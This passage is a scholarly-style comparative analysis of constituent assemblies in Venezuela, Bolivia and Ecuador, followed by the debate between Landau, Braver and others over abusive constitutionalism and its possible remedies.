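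The national ballot gave minorities some protection because each voter could mark only ten names for the 24 seats. If all of Chávez's supporters had marked the same ten names, they would have elected those ten and left 14 seats to others. Chávez instead put forward twenty candidates and divided them into two lists, one for voters in the eastern states and one for voters in the west.

The tactic was risky, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 66 of every 100 voters supported Chávez, that they split evenly between east and west, and that everyone used all ten votes. Each of his twenty candidates would then have received 33 votes. If the other 34 voters had agreed on ten candidates of their own, each of those would have received 34 votes and won. They evidently did not agree, since all twenty of his candidates won and only four opponents did.

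Brewer-Carías considers the electoral rule unconstitutional as well as unfair, because Article 113 of the 1961 constitution guaranteed minorities proportional representation. If he is right, no authority could have adopted the rule without a constitutional reform. After the June ruling, though, a challenger would have had to persuade the court to overturn something it had just called supreme. Voters had approved the rule in April as part of a package that also set the assembly's size and required a ratifying referendum, so they could not reject it separately.

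### What a proportional result would have been

In the election of 25 July, 46.3 percent of registered voters took part. Candidates backed by Chávez won 65.8 percent of the votes and 123 seats, or 94 percent of the total. The three indigenous members also supported him, bringing his supporters to 126, though some counts are as low as 121. Of the five remaining members, one came from AD and four were independents. Because each person cast several votes, the 65.8 percent only approximates the share of voters who supported his candidates.

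Two-thirds of 131 is 87.3, so a two-thirds majority needed 88 members. Exact proportionality would have given Chávez's supporters 86.

Proportional systems have to round to whole seats, and the outcome was close enough for the rounding to matter. Venezuela elected its legislatures by the D'Hondt method, which divides each list's votes by one, two, three and so on, and awards the seats to the highest results. It tends to favour a large list over divided rivals. The table applies the method to the 128 seats outside the indigenous process, then adds the three indigenous members. It shows the result with all the opposition votes on a single list and with those votes split equally among ten.

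| Method | Chávez's supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 126 | 5 |
| 65.8 percent of 131 seats | 86 | 45 |
| D'Hondt, one opposition list | 87 | 44 |
| D'Hondt, ten equal opposition lists | 91 | 40 |

A proportional election would therefore have given the government's supporters just under two-thirds of the seats if the opposition had united, and slightly over two-thirds if it had split, which was more likely given the state of the old parties. This estimate assumes a single national constituency, the most proportional arrangement available. Separate D'Hondt contests in the states, which averaged little more than four seats each, would probably have given the largest movement more seats.

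Proportional representation would have given the opposition 40 or more members to argue its case, but they could have blocked decisions only if the April rules had also required a two-thirds vote. Chávez, who drafted the rules, had no reason to include that requirement. The rules let the assembly write its own procedures, and 66 members made a majority. On any of these calculations, Chávez's supporters could have outvoted everyone else by a wide margin, whereas no party in Colombia's assembly had a majority.

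## Bolivia and Ecuador, 2006–2009: two different copies of the Venezuelan method

Besides writing a constitution, the assembly that Venezuelans elected in July 1999 shut down or rebuilt Congress, the Supreme Court and local governments, and passed laws on a wide range of subjects. As Landau describes, it did this in the name of original constituent power. Voters ratified its constitution on 15 December, just over ten months after Chávez signed the decree calling the first referendum.

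Two other Andean presidents soon came to office promising an assembly. Rafael Correa, an economist who became president of Ecuador in January 2007, followed Chávez's method closely. Evo Morales, a coca growers' leader who had become president of Bolivia a year earlier, followed it much less closely. Bolivia's indigenous organizations had been asking for a new constitution since before Chávez came to power, and Congress had already amended the existing constitution to allow for an assembly.

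### Bolivia: a majority that could not reach two-thirds

Congress adopted that amendment in February 2004, four months after protesters had driven a president from office. Its legality was doubtful. An amendment had to pass in two stages, first as a law declaring that it was needed and then, in the next constitutional term, as the amendment itself. The first-stage law, from 2002, had not mentioned an assembly. The Constitutional Tribunal dismissed a challenge in its ruling 310/2004, holding that it had no competence to decide the matter. Braver considers the clause illegal. Landau concedes that it was arguably defective but notes that the main parties later treated it as part of the constitution. It therefore became lawful by acceptance before voters elected an assembly.

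The clause required a two-thirds vote of the members of Congress present to pass a law calling the assembly. Morales's party, the Movement Toward Socialism (MAS), controlled the lower house but not the Senate and held well under two-thirds of the seats in the two chambers combined, so it had to bargain.

Bolivia's National Congress gave both sides something in its *Ley de 6 de marzo de 2006*. Under Article 3, the assembly exercised the people's sovereignty and did not answer to the constituted powers, but its only purpose was the total reform of the constitution, and it could not interfere with the work of those powers. It had between six months and a year to finish. The single purpose and the time limit were consistent with Sieyès's theory of constituent power. Two-thirds of the members present had to approve the text, which then needed an absolute majority in a ratifying referendum. If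 voters rejected it, the old constitution would remain in force.

The electoral formula protected the opposition too. Each of 70 districts elected three members, two from the leading party and one from the runner-up. Each of the nine departments, Bolivia's regions, elected another five: two from the leading party and one each from the parties in second, third and fourth place. A party that came first everywhere would normally win 140 district seats and 18 departmental ones, or 158 of 255. Two-thirds of the full assembly was 170. (A party could win more only where the third or fourth party fell below 5 percent of the vote.)

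According to MDWiki's *2006 Bolivian Constituent Assembly election*, MAS won 50.7 percent of the vote and 137 seats (54 percent of the total) on 2 July 2006. Podemos, the main conservative party, won 60 seats with 15.3 percent of the vote because the seat allocation formula, unlike Venezuela's, generously rewarded second place.

### Seven months on the voting rule

With 137 seats, MAS could win any simple-majority vote but was 33 short of 170. If everyone attended, 86 members could block the final text. Podemos needed only 26 allies from the smaller parties to reach that number.

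The convening law set the majority needed to approve the text as a whole but not the individual articles. The assembly opened in Sucre in August 2006 and spent its first months on this question instead of the constitution. JURIST's *Bolivia leftist party gains leverage in constitutional assembly* (2006) reports that in November MAS pushed through a rule that a simple majority would decide everything except the final text. Under that rule, the opposition would have had to accept or reject a finished document after losing the votes on its individual articles. Rejection would have been hard to defend in public, and MAS could have blamed the opposition for leaving the country without a new constitution.

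In December, a committee from both sides proposed a compromise that required a two-thirds vote for some articles and a simple majority for others. MAS rewrote the proposal to favour a simple majority, which the opposition called a "trick", according to LatinNews' *New argument over voting system* (2006). Opponents went on hunger strike, and a very large rally in the eastern city of Santa Cruz demanded two-thirds voting and regional autonomy. The two sides settled only in February 2007, agreeing that individual articles would need two-thirds and that voters would decide any dispute the assembly could not resolve.

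By then the assembly had used up half of its year, and the dispute over the rule had delayed MAS. Only the existing Congress could extend the deadline, so the government had to negotiate with the opposition there. In August Congress extended it to 14 December.

### Sucre and Oruro

The crisis came over which city should be the capital. Sucre was the capital in law, but the president and Congress had been in La Paz since a civil war in 1899. Sucre's leaders wanted them back, and the eastern opposition took up the cause. In August 2007 the assembly's majority removed the question from the agenda. Protests in Sucre then kept the assembly from meeting for most of the next three months.

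In late November the assembly's leaders moved the session to a military school on the edge of the city. Soldiers and police guarded the building while MAS and its allies approved the draft in outline on 24 November, with most of the opposition absent. Three people died in the fighting between protesters and police, and hundreds were injured. The police then withdrew from Sucre.

Congress passed a law allowing the assembly to meet elsewhere, and its leaders chose Oruro, a highland city that supported Morales. The members approved the detailed text there in a single overnight session on 8 and 9 December, which most of the opposition boycotted. JURIST's *Bolivia constitutional assembly approves new constitution* (2007) puts the votes in favour at 153 of 255, which the opposition regarded as too few.

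The 153 votes were enough because the convening law required two-thirds of the members present. They fell short of two-thirds of the whole assembly, but they met the threshold as long as no more than 229 members attended, and far fewer did. Had all 255 members come and the other 102 voted no, the text would have failed with 60 percent. The boycott therefore helped the draft to pass. Opponents replied that they could not safely attend a session surrounded by government supporters. If true, this is a serious objection to the vote, because a rule that counts only the members present protects a minority only if its members can attend.

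One article, on the maximum size of a landholding, fell short, and the assembly left it to the voters. The rest of the constitution still had to reach a referendum.

### What the opposition gained in Congress

The opposition had failed to stop the text in the assembly, but it still had its votes in Congress and the support of the eastern departments. In February 2008, government supporters kept opposition members out of the building while Congress passed a law calling the ratifying referendum for May. The National Electoral Court suspended the referendum in March because there was too little time to prepare it. It also suspended the autonomy votes that several eastern departments had called, but those departments held them anyway.

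In August Morales won a recall referendum with about 67 percent of the vote, and the main eastern governors survived theirs. Morales then called the constitutional referendum by decree, but the Electoral Court ruled that this required a law passed by Congress. In September protesters in the east seized public buildings and damaged a gas pipeline, and at least eleven people died in a clash in the department of Pando, most of them peasants who supported the government.

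Negotiators in Congress then reopened the text, although no rule gave Congress the power to edit an assembly's draft. On 21 October they agreed on changes to more than 100 of its 411 articles and set a date for the referendum. The revised text gave the departments more autonomy. It also exempted existing estates from the new limit on landholdings, which mattered a great deal to large landowners in the east. Morales agreed that his current term would count towards the new limit of two, so he could run only once more. About 61 percent of voters approved the constitution on 25 January 2009, though majorities in four eastern and southern departments voted no.

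The opposition held more than a third of the seats in the assembly, which gave it time and an argument that the Oruro vote was invalid. It got its substantive concessions from Congress, which could still bargain because the assembly had never closed it. The promise on re-election proved weaker than it seemed, because a new constitutional court let Morales run again in 2013.

Courts did little to bring about this outcome. In May 2007 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that Supreme Court judges whom Morales had appointed temporarily could not continue serving. He asked Congress to put the tribunal's magistrates on trial, and the lower house brought charges. By the end of the year, resignations had left the tribunal with one of its five magistrates. In July 2008 she ordered a halt to the recall referendum, but the Electoral Court went ahead with it, arguing that one magistrate could not rule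 alone.

### Ecuador: the electoral tribunal removes 57 members of Congress

Correa had run for president without fielding any candidates for Congress, so he took office with no members of his own there. Parties opposed to an assembly held about 70 of the 100 seats, according to *Ecuador*, a political scientist's account of that year (Machado Puertas 2008). Under the 1998 constitution, Congress had to wait a year between its two debates on an amendment and then pass it by a two-thirds majority.

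On 15 January 2007, his first day in office, Correa signed a decree calling a referendum on an assembly. The article he relied on let the president consult voters on matters of great importance, but not on constitutional reform, which the constitution dealt with separately, so his lawyers had to argue that an assembly to write a new constitution was not a constitutional reform. Chávez's lawyers had used an electoral statute in a similar way.

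The Supreme Electoral Tribunal, whose members came from the political parties, first sent the decree to Congress. The party of former president Lucio Gutiérrez held the decisive votes there. Machado Puertas reports that it apparently traded its support for control of the comptroller's and public prosecutor's offices, and turned against Correa once it had them. On 13 February Congress declared the referendum urgent but added conditions. One barred the assembly from dismissing officials already elected, as JURIST's *Ecuador constitutional court warns president to respect pending decision* (2007) notes. Correa sent the tribunal a version without that condition, and the tribunal adopted it on 1 March.

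On 6 March opposition members of Congress voted to replace the tribunal's president. Human Rights Watch (2007) counted 52 of them, while most other accounts give 57. The next day the tribunal dismissed 57 members of Congress. It cited an article of the electoral law that made it the highest authority in the country during an election and let it remove any official who obstructed the vote. Brewer-Carías (2007), in *Constitution Making Process in Defraudation of the Constitution and Authoritarian Government*, objects that the constitution let only voters remove a member of Congress, through a recall. The Los Angeles Times article *57 legislators kept out of Ecuador's Congress* reports that the four tribunal members who dismissed the legislators were the same four the legislators had been trying to impeach.

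Human Rights Watch concluded that neither replacing the tribunal's president nor dismissing the 57 members of Congress had any credible legal basis. But only the dismissals took effect, because police surrounded Congress and kept the 57 out. That left 43 members, too few for a quorum. On 20 March, 21 substitutes took seats against their parties' orders. Ecuadorians called the result the "Congress of the tablecloths", because some substitutes had covered their faces with tablecloths when reporters found them at a hotel. The substitutes gave Correa a majority in Congress, although his party had won no seats.

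### The judges who ruled against the dismissals

Before the Constitutional Tribunal ruled on the referendum, Correa announced that he would ignore unfavourable decisions. The tribunal's president answered that disregarding a ruling was a crime, but neither statement had much effect on the other side.

In late March Juan Ramírez, a criminal court judge in the province of Guayas, ordered the dismissed legislators back into Congress. The electoral tribunal fired him under the same article it had used against them. Brewer-Carías records that it fired other lower-court judges, and that its members threatened to do the same to the Constitutional Tribunal.

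In early April the Constitutional Tribunal upheld the dismissals, according to JURIST's *Ecuador constitutional court upholds removal of legislators* (2007). But on 23 April, eight days after the referendum, it ordered about 50 of the legislators reinstated. Correa called the new ruling "illegal" and "shameless" (quoted in JURIST, 2007). The next day Congress, with the substitutes voting, removed all nine judges.

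Congress claimed that the judges' terms had expired in January, but Human Rights Watch found nothing to support this in the resolution that appointed them in February 2006. The constitution gave them four years, and Congress could remove them only by impeachment. But Machado Puertas thinks that party interests did more than legal reasoning to decide the cases, and that the tribunal accepted the legislators' claim when its own survival was already under debate. Congressional majorities had routinely dismissed judges they disliked before Correa became president, and had removed the judges of this tribunal twice in the previous three years.

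By the end of April another judge had ordered the arrest of 24 of the former legislators for sedition. Correa himself called the order ill-timed.

### An assembly with "full powers"

The convening referendum of 15 April gave Correa a stronger mandate than Chávez had received. About 82 percent voted yes. Voting was compulsory for most adults, and the 5.35 million yes votes came from 58 percent of all registered voters, compared with about a third in Venezuela.

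The question asked voters to approve an assembly "with full powers" to transform the institutions of the state and write a constitution. But under Article 1 of the assembly's statute, which Tribunal Supremo Electoral (2007) printed with the question, both the institutional changes and the constitution would take effect only if voters approved the constitution in a second referendum. Brewer-Carías warned in June that the phrase about transforming institutions could still give the assembly two jobs, as had happened in Venezuela, unless the Constitutional Tribunal clarified it before the election. By then Congress had removed the judges who might have clarified it.

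Voters elected the assembly on 30 September under a largely proportional system. Correa's movement, Alianza PAIS, won 80 of the 130 seats, seven of them in alliance with smaller groups. It received 69 percent of the votes cast for whole party lists in the national constituency, so its share of seats did not exaggerate its support. The statute required an absolute majority of the members, or 66 votes, for every decision, so the movement could approve every article of the constitution without outside votes.

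Ecuador's assembly adopted Mandate No. 1 on its first day, 29 November. The Carter Center's *Informe sobre la Asamblea Constituyente de la República del Ecuador* (2008) gives the vote on each article. The assembly placed its decisions above every other legal norm (90 votes). Any judge who accepted a case against them would lose office and face prosecution. It put Congress in recess without pay or immunity and took over its power to legislate (110 votes). It ended the terms of the comptroller, the chief prosecutor, the ombudsman and several regulators, and named temporary replacements (87 votes). It kept the Supreme Court, the Constitutional Tribunal and the electoral tribunal in office (91 votes), and confirmed Correa as president.

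Opposition members objected that the statute did not let the assembly close Congress or dismiss officials before the second referendum. They were right about the text. Supporters could cite the words "full powers", but the sentence about the second referendum has no purpose if those powers applied at once. The Constitutional Tribunal, by then made up of new judges, took up a challenge to the mandate in *Caso 0043-07-TC* (2008, records of Ecuador's Constitutional Court). The mandate stayed in force.

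The assembly governed for the next eight months. It passed 20 mandates and six laws, all six at the government's request, and granted amnesties and pardons to about 2,000 people. One mandate cancelled about 3,100 mining concessions, roughly 80 percent of the total. Another barred courts from issuing emergency orders against the seizure of property from the former owners of a failed bank. About 70,000 people visited the assembly's seat in Montecristi, near the Pacific coast, and its staff processed 1,632 proposals from citizens.

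Passing legislation left the assembly less time to work on the constitution. In June 2008 its president, Alberto Acosta, asked for a few more weeks so that members could debate the articles properly. Alianza PAIS had a large enough majority to set the schedule alone, and its leaders refused because they wanted to meet the July deadline and hold the referendum while they expected to win it. Acosta resigned, and the assembly approved the draft on 24 July.

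About 64 percent of voters ratified the constitution on 28 September. The old Congress never returned. The assembly kept its legislative powers during the campaign, and its *De conformación de la Comisión Legislativa y de Fiscalización* then created a commission of assembly members to legislate until the next elections. The transitional rules called for a lottery to choose 21 of the 31 Supreme Court judges for a new, smaller court. Most of those chosen refused to serve, and substitute judges took their places. The Constitutional Tribunal declared itself the new Constitutional Court.

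### What separates Bolivia from the other two

The table counts months from the decree or law that began each process to the ratifying referendum.

| | Venezuela | Ecuador | Bolivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's seats | 126 of 131 (96%) | 80 of 130 (62%) | 137 of 255 (54%) |
| Majority required | Simple majority, under the assembly's own rules | Absolute majority of members | Two-thirds of members present for the final text |
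| Governed while drafting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Congress | Restricted, then dissolved | 57 members removed, then suspended for good | Kept sitting and revised the draft |
| Courts | Many judges removed, Supreme Court replaced | Constitutional judges removed in 2007, Supreme Court replaced after ratification | Constitutional Tribunal reduced to one magistrate |
| Months | 10 | 20 | 35 |

The courts explain the least about why the outcomes differed. Venezuela's assembly ignored the limits that judges set, and judges in Ecuador lost their jobs. Bolivia's Congress survived even though the country had no working constitutional court for the last year of the process. The electoral authorities mattered more. Ecuador's removed the president's opponents from Congress, while Bolivia's twice stopped Morales from holding the referendum on his own terms, and he complied each time.

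The governing party's share of seats does not explain the difference between the assemblies. Ecuador's governing party had a share much closer to that of Bolivia's than to that of Venezuela's, yet Ecuador's assembly behaved like Venezuela's. Bolivia's governing party, MAS, also held more than half the seats, so it could have won a vote to suspend Congress if a simple majority had been enough.

The two-thirds rule is a more promising explanation because only Bolivia had it. Landau says the rules plausibly kept Morales from writing the constitution alone, though he describes them as "bruised and even broken at key points". But the votes in Ecuador suggest that the rule would not have been enough by itself. Two-thirds of the Ecuadorian assembly's 130 seats is 87, and every reported vote on Mandate No. 1 reached that number. The suspension of Congress passed with 110 votes, at least 30 of them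 from outside Correa's 80 seats. Small parties might have asked for concessions if Correa had needed their votes, but most members already supported closing Congress. In Bolivia, the rule was in force at Oruro, and MAS still got its text approved.

Regional opposition explains more of what happened after Oruro. Morales had a draft that he considered valid, but ten months later he let Congress rewrite a quarter of it. In between, the eastern departments had voted for autonomy, kept their governors and shown that they could interrupt the gas exports on which the state depended. Ecuador's opposition started with about 70 percent of Congress, a larger share than Bolivia's ever had, but its members had no comparable regional backing when the police shut them out. Guayaquil, the largest city, had an opposition mayor, but Correa's movement won 10 of the 18 seats in the surrounding province.

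Regional power therefore seems to have done more than any voting rule to make Morales negotiate. But the eastern leaders could bargain through legal institutions because Congress was still open and the Electoral Court insisted that only Congress could call the vote. People died in Sucre and Pando before the two sides reached an agreement. Landau (2013), in *Constitution-Making Gone Wrong*, argues that a specialized assembly with broad participation can raise the risk of the worst outcomes, and he regards Bolivia as a near breakdown. Braver answers that Bolivians who had endured five years of protest knew the harm involved and accepted it, and that the resulting constitution had reasonable checks by regional standards. They disagree more about whether the constitution justified the way it was made than about the constitution itself.

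Three cases are too few to separate influences that occurred together. Bolivia alone had both the two-thirds rule and strong regional opposition, so the comparison cannot show whether either would have been enough on its own. Bolivia also differed because MAS already controlled one house of Congress, while Chávez and Correa faced legislatures run by their opponents and had much more to gain from closing them. All three presidents were popular and won their ratifying referendums, so these cases provide no evidence about attempts that failed at an earlier stage.

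These cases also do not include an assembly in which the government lacked a majority of seats, as it did in Colombia in 1991. The parties there had to bargain even without a comparable regional revolt. Whether a government holds 54 or 96 percent of the seats may therefore matter less than whether it holds 54 or 45 percent.

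## The idea of abusive constitutionalism and the dispute about it

In the Andean cases, new constitutions came in under elected presidents, without soldiers overthrowing a government, and voters in Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia approved the final texts. David Landau, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that a country can still lose much of its democracy this way. He calls this abusive constitutionalism, a concept that his critic Braver says "has set the agenda for scholarship on popular constitution-making".

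### What the term means

In *Abusive Constitutionalism*, Landau (2013) defines the term as the use of mechanisms of constitutional change, meaning formal amendment and replacement, to make a state significantly less democratic than it was before. A president who bribes judges but leaves the constitution alone falls outside the definition, although bribery and abusive constitutional change often go together.

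"Less democratic" is a matter of degree. *Constitucionalismo Abusivo* (2020), a Portuguese translation of Landau's article, measures it by how far incumbents and their opponents compete on equal terms in elections, and by how well the state protects the rights of individuals and minority groups. The two could move in opposite directions, but Landau finds that they fell together in the countries he studied. A government that controls courts, prosecutors and electoral commissions can both tilt elections and ignore rights.

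The measure leaves out popular participation. Landau acknowledges that some scholars credit the Venezuelan and Ecuadorian constitutions with advances in participation, such as recall votes against a sitting president. But he doubts that they achieved much in practice, and cites Brewer-Carías's finding that Venezuela never applied the clauses giving civil society groups a part in choosing Supreme Court judges. Still, defenders of the assemblies value participation above all, so leaving it out settles part of the argument in advance.

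The usual result is what the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way call competitive authoritarianism, rather than a dictatorship. Elections take place and the opposition sometimes wins, but the government uses state media, public money and friendly courts to make that unlikely. Landau thinks such regimes have become more common because coups have become rarer and riskier since the Cold War. The ratings he cites from Freedom House, an American organization, give this only modest support. Between 1972 and 2012 the share of countries rated "not free" fell from 46 to 24 percent, while the share rated "partly free", his stand-in for hybrid regimes, rose from 25 to 30 percent. The share rated "free" grew more, from 29 to 46 percent. The ratings also don't show how many hybrid regimes came about through constitutional change, so he has to rely on individual cases for that.

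It is unclear whether the definition concerns purpose or effect. Landau's measure is about effects, but one of his main examples is an attempt that failed, so purpose must also matter. He and Rosalind Dixon, an Australian constitutional lawyer, made intention explicit when they extended the idea to judges. *Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon, 2020) applies that label to rulings that intentionally attack the "minimum core of electoral democracy". According to *Constitutions and Abusive Electoral Regulation*, this core is the norms and institutions that almost all democratic theorists consider essential. A narrower core leaves less room to argue about what counts as democracy, but it doesn't make intentions easier to prove.

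### Why replacement escapes the usual defences

The failed attempt was in Colombia. Álvaro Uribe, elected president in 2002, got Congress to amend the constitution to let him serve a second term, and in 2005 the Constitutional Court let the amendment stand. Four years later his supporters in Congress approved a referendum on a third term. The court blocked it in 2010, partly because a twelve-year presidency would have let him influence the choice of almost every official who was supposed to check him. Uribe complied, although his approval rating was above 60 percent and he would almost certainly have won the vote.

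Landau's example of replacement is Venezuela, while Hungary combined amendment and replacement. Fidesz, a conservative party, won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats in 2010, enough to amend the constitution alone. It passed ten amendments in the last months of that year, including one that removed most of the Constitutional Court's jurisdiction over taxes and the budget. It then wrote a new constitution in parliament, with almost no contribution from the opposition. The changes enlarged the court from 11 to 15 members and lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which created many vacancies at once.

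Landau thinks replacement is probably the more dangerous method because it can change many institutions at once. Packing one court or closing one agency seldom does lasting damage to a democracy if other institutions still work. Leaders who replace the whole constitution can also argue that everyone who held office under the old one has lost their mandate, as Chávez's assembly did.

The legal defences are mostly aimed at amendments rather than constituent assemblies. Courts in India, Turkey and Colombia have claimed the power to annul amendments that violate the constitution's basic principles. Scholars such as Vicki Jackson answer the charge that this lets judges overrule the people by saying that judges close only one route and leave a more demanding one open. Colombia's court likewise holds that Congress may amend the constitution, but only the people acting through a constituent assembly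 may replace it. Landau objects that this treats every replacement as the people's own work, although a leader can control an assembly as easily as a legislature. A court that blocks an amendment on these grounds also points the president towards a constituent assembly.

Another defence is "militant democracy", a doctrine developed in West Germany after the Nazi period, which lets courts ban parties that seek to abolish democracy. It works best against small parties with openly anti-democratic programmes, since a court can hardly ban a movement that has just won most of the vote and promises more democracy.

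International rules have a similar gap. Many regional organizations have adopted "democracy clauses", which penalize governments that take power in flagrant breach of the constitution. These clauses are effective against military coups, but much less so against a president who acts by constitutional or ambiguous means. European institutions responded to Hungary, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that the lower retirement age was unlawful age discrimination. Fidesz modified some of its policies, but these cases dealt with one measure at a time, and by then the party had already made many other changes.

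### The definition applied to three assemblies

Colombia's 1991 assembly was convened against the text of the old constitution and cut short the term of an elected Congress. It was still not abusive by Landau's definition, which depends on the state of democracy afterwards. The Liberals lost control of the drafting, voters chose a new Congress within months, and the constitution created the court that later stopped Uribe from seeking a third term. But a measurement taken in August 1991, while Congress was in recess, would have shown less democracy than one taken in June. The definition needs to specify when democracy should be measured, and Landau doesn't do this.

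Venezuela fits better, because the old constitution had barred presidents from immediate re-election and the new one let Chávez serve two consecutive six-year terms. Presidential powers grew by 121 percent on an unpublished index that Landau cites. But some of the decline came later and by other means. Landau notes that Venezuelan judges still acted as a check in Chávez's early years and lost their independence over time, and that a separate amendment abolished presidential term limits in 2009. The new constitution made these steps easier.

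Even Landau assessed Bolivia differently in two articles from 2013. In one, he listed Morales with Chávez and Correa as presidents who had used constitutional replacement to remove checks and consolidate competitive authoritarian regimes. In the other, as Braver points out, he concluded that the new constitution had "helped to unify the country and reduce regional tensions". The text that voters approved in 2009 limited Morales to one more term and gave the regions more autonomy. It also recognized indigenous peoples whom earlier governments had excluded, which counts in its favour on the minority-rights part of the measure. The case for calling it abusive rests mainly on later events, above all the ruling that let Morales run again.

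In each case the verdict depends on events after the assembly dissolved. A voter or judge deciding whether to allow an assembly doesn't have that information, and can only estimate the risk of abuse from features such as who writes the electoral rules and whether one party can pass the text alone.

### Braver's case for assemblies without legal authority

Braver, a legal scholar then at Tufts University, agrees with Landau about the danger but thinks the proposed remedy would do almost as much harm. He argues that in the Andes, convening an assembly outside the law was the only workable way to get badly needed reforms.

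1. Colombia, Venezuela and Bolivia faced crises of representation so deep that most people agreed on the need for constitutional change.
2. Their congresses had tried to make radical changes by amendment and failed, five times in Colombia, twice in Venezuela and once in Bolivia.
3. The congresses were themselves the problem. Citizens saw them as tools of drug cartels, oil interests or large landowners, so only an elected assembly had the standing to write a new constitution.
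4. The constitutions had no provision for such an assembly, so nobody could convene one legally.

Landau does not dispute that the countries needed reform, but he accepts the last step of the argument only for Colombia, where the Supreme Court had ruled out even an amendment that would have made an assembly possible. Venezuela's 1961 constitution had a procedure for "general reform", and Landau says Chávez did not seek to use it because it needed the consent of Congress. In Ecuador, he says, legislators were already negotiating the rules for an assembly when Correa went around them. On this account, the two presidents wanted more control over a process that might have happened anyway on terms the opposition could accept, rather than a way out of a blockage.

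This reply also corrected Landau's 2013 claim that the Venezuelan constitution could be changed only by amendments passed in Congress and contained nothing on its own replacement. That description suited Braver's argument better than Landau's.

Venezuela's procedure for general reform might not have worked. It required a two-thirds vote, and by Brewer-Carías's account the leaders of the congressional majority did not want to change the constitution. Braver can fairly add this to the two earlier failures he cites. But Chávez never put a proposal to them, and a president who had just won 56 percent of the vote could have applied a lot of pressure. Ecuador is a better example for Landau, because its Congress did approve a referendum on the condition that the assembly leave elected officials in place, and Correa removed that condition.

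The third step is also weaker than it looks. Venezuelan voters had elected the members of Congress a month before they elected Chávez. A legislature with a fresh mandate is hard to dismiss as a relic, even if the same voters tell pollsters they despise it as an institution.

If all four steps hold, they justify calling an assembly without legal authority, but not the electoral rules that gave Chávez's supporters nearly every seat or closing a congress during the drafting. Braver largely agrees. He endorses Landau's proposal that assemblies should contain a real diversity of parties, and adds that its advocates must answer populist presidents, who describe the minorities they exclude as oligarchs and enemies of the revolution. He would answer them by redefining "the people" so that the idea includes opponents and limits what an assembly may do.

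Landau finds Braver's criteria appealing but doubts that they would work once officials had to apply them. Overreaching leaders would invoke the improved theory, and judges under pressure would rule on it. A court would have to distinguish a process like Colombia's from one like Venezuela's while it was under way, without a scholar's hindsight and with a popular president threatening to ignore the ruling.

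Braver's remaining charge is that Landau is biased towards the status quo. He quotes Landau's description of constitution-making as "an essentially preservative rather than a transformative process" and asks what was worth preserving in societies that had stigmatized indigenous people and workers for centuries. Landau's 2018 reply concentrates on whether the assemblies were necessary and largely does not address this charge. He partly answers it in his earlier article, where he argues that policies tend to get worse and rights violations more common when people can no longer vote leaders out, whatever the leaders' ideology. Landau's *Populist Constitutions* (2018) comes closer to Braver's view by treating populism as a possible corrective to stagnating democracies as well as a threat to them. But Landau has no rule for judging a constitution that gives an excluded majority more rights while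 making its president harder to remove, which is roughly the kind of constitution he and Braver are arguing about.

By Braver's count, freely elected assemblies wrote five of the six new constitutions adopted in South America after the Cold War. He considers the record mixed, because Venezuela and Ecuador concentrated power in the president while Colombia and Bolivia produced reasonable checks. The two good results came from the assemblies in which the government had to bargain. This pattern fits both men's views.

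### Partlett, Colón-Ríos and González-Jácome

William Partlett, who wrote the Brookings commentary on Chávez's constitutional legacy, is more suspicious of assemblies than Landau is. He studied constitution-making after communism in Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia, and argues that parliaments deliberate better than irregular assemblies convened in the people's name. In Russia, his best-known case, President Boris Yeltsin won a referendum in 1993, then took the drafting of the constitution away from the elected parliament and gave it to a hand-picked conference. He also shut down a constitutional court that had ruled against him. The result was a strong presidency that outlasted Yeltsin.

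Braver objects that four of Partlett's five examples had no constituent assembly, and that Yeltsin appointed the assembly in the fifth, Russia. He is right that these cases are weak evidence of how elected assemblies deliberate. They are better evidence of what happens at an earlier stage, because Yeltsin, like Chávez, used a popular vote to take constitution-making away from a legislature he did not control.

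Joel Colón-Ríos, a constitutional theorist, defends the power that Partlett fears. Landau describes his "weak constitutionalism" as the view that the people may remake their constitutional order at any time, without restrictions from the existing one. This view has democratic appeal because, if the amendment rules are the only route, rules approved by voters who died long ago can give a present-day minority a permanent veto. The political theorist Jon Elster adds a practical argument, that assemblies chosen for the purpose deliberate better and write better constitutions. Neither argument provides a way to distinguish the people from a president with a temporary majority. Landau objects that the whole tradition, from Sieyès onwards, offers no way to restrain an abusive replacement of the constitution.

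In *On Abusive Constitutionalism* (2015), the Colombian legal historian Jorge González-Jácome doubts that the practice is new. He points out that Latin America's military rulers also cared about constitutional law. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile justified the 1973 coup in the language of emergency powers and appointed a commission of eminent jurists, who debated whether the junta held constituent power. In Argentina, the juntas of 1966 and 1976 issued documents with constitutional rank but never formally repealed the constitution. Landau concedes that manipulating constitutions has a long history in the region, but he thinks the difference is that leaders now do it without a coup.

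González-Jácome also finds it "strange" that scholars apply the label mainly to the Global South, as if Latin American law were a failed copy of the northern original. This criticism applies only partly to Landau, since Hungary is central to his article and he also criticized a Japanese government plan to let a simple parliamentary majority, instead of two-thirds, initiate amendments. By 2020 he and Dixon were asking whether judges in the United States could be turned against democracy.

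His last criticism is harder to dismiss. Latin American politics since the 1980s has centred on whether economies should be open to world markets or protected by the state, and González-Jácome sees constitutions as a record of who is winning. Each side entrenches itself because it believes that losing one election could change the country's course permanently. That belief gives both sides little reason to share the drafting with their opponents, so remedies that depend on compromise look less promising. Entrenchment is no less harmful for this, and González-Jácome himself regards autocracy as undesirable.

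### Harder rules for basic changes

One remedy is to make some parts of a constitution harder to change than others. In South Africa, most amendments need two-thirds of the National Assembly, but changes to the founding values or to the amendment rule itself need 75 percent. Protecting the rule matters because a smaller majority could otherwise remove it. A clause added to Hungary's old constitution in 1995 required four-fifths of parliament to approve the procedure for writing a new one, but Fidesz deleted it with two-thirds. The clause had probably expired by then, though the political theorist Andrew Arato argued that it was still in force.

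Landau thinks that such tiers usually protect the wrong provisions. Germany and South Africa give their highest protection to principles such as human dignity, which an ambitious president has no need to repeal. He needs control over the number of judges, their terms and how they are chosen, and most constitutions leave those rules in the lower tier. Trying to list every vulnerable clause would not solve the problem, because a government that cannot enlarge a court can reduce its jurisdiction or retire its members early. A constitution that entrenched everything would also be impossible to update.

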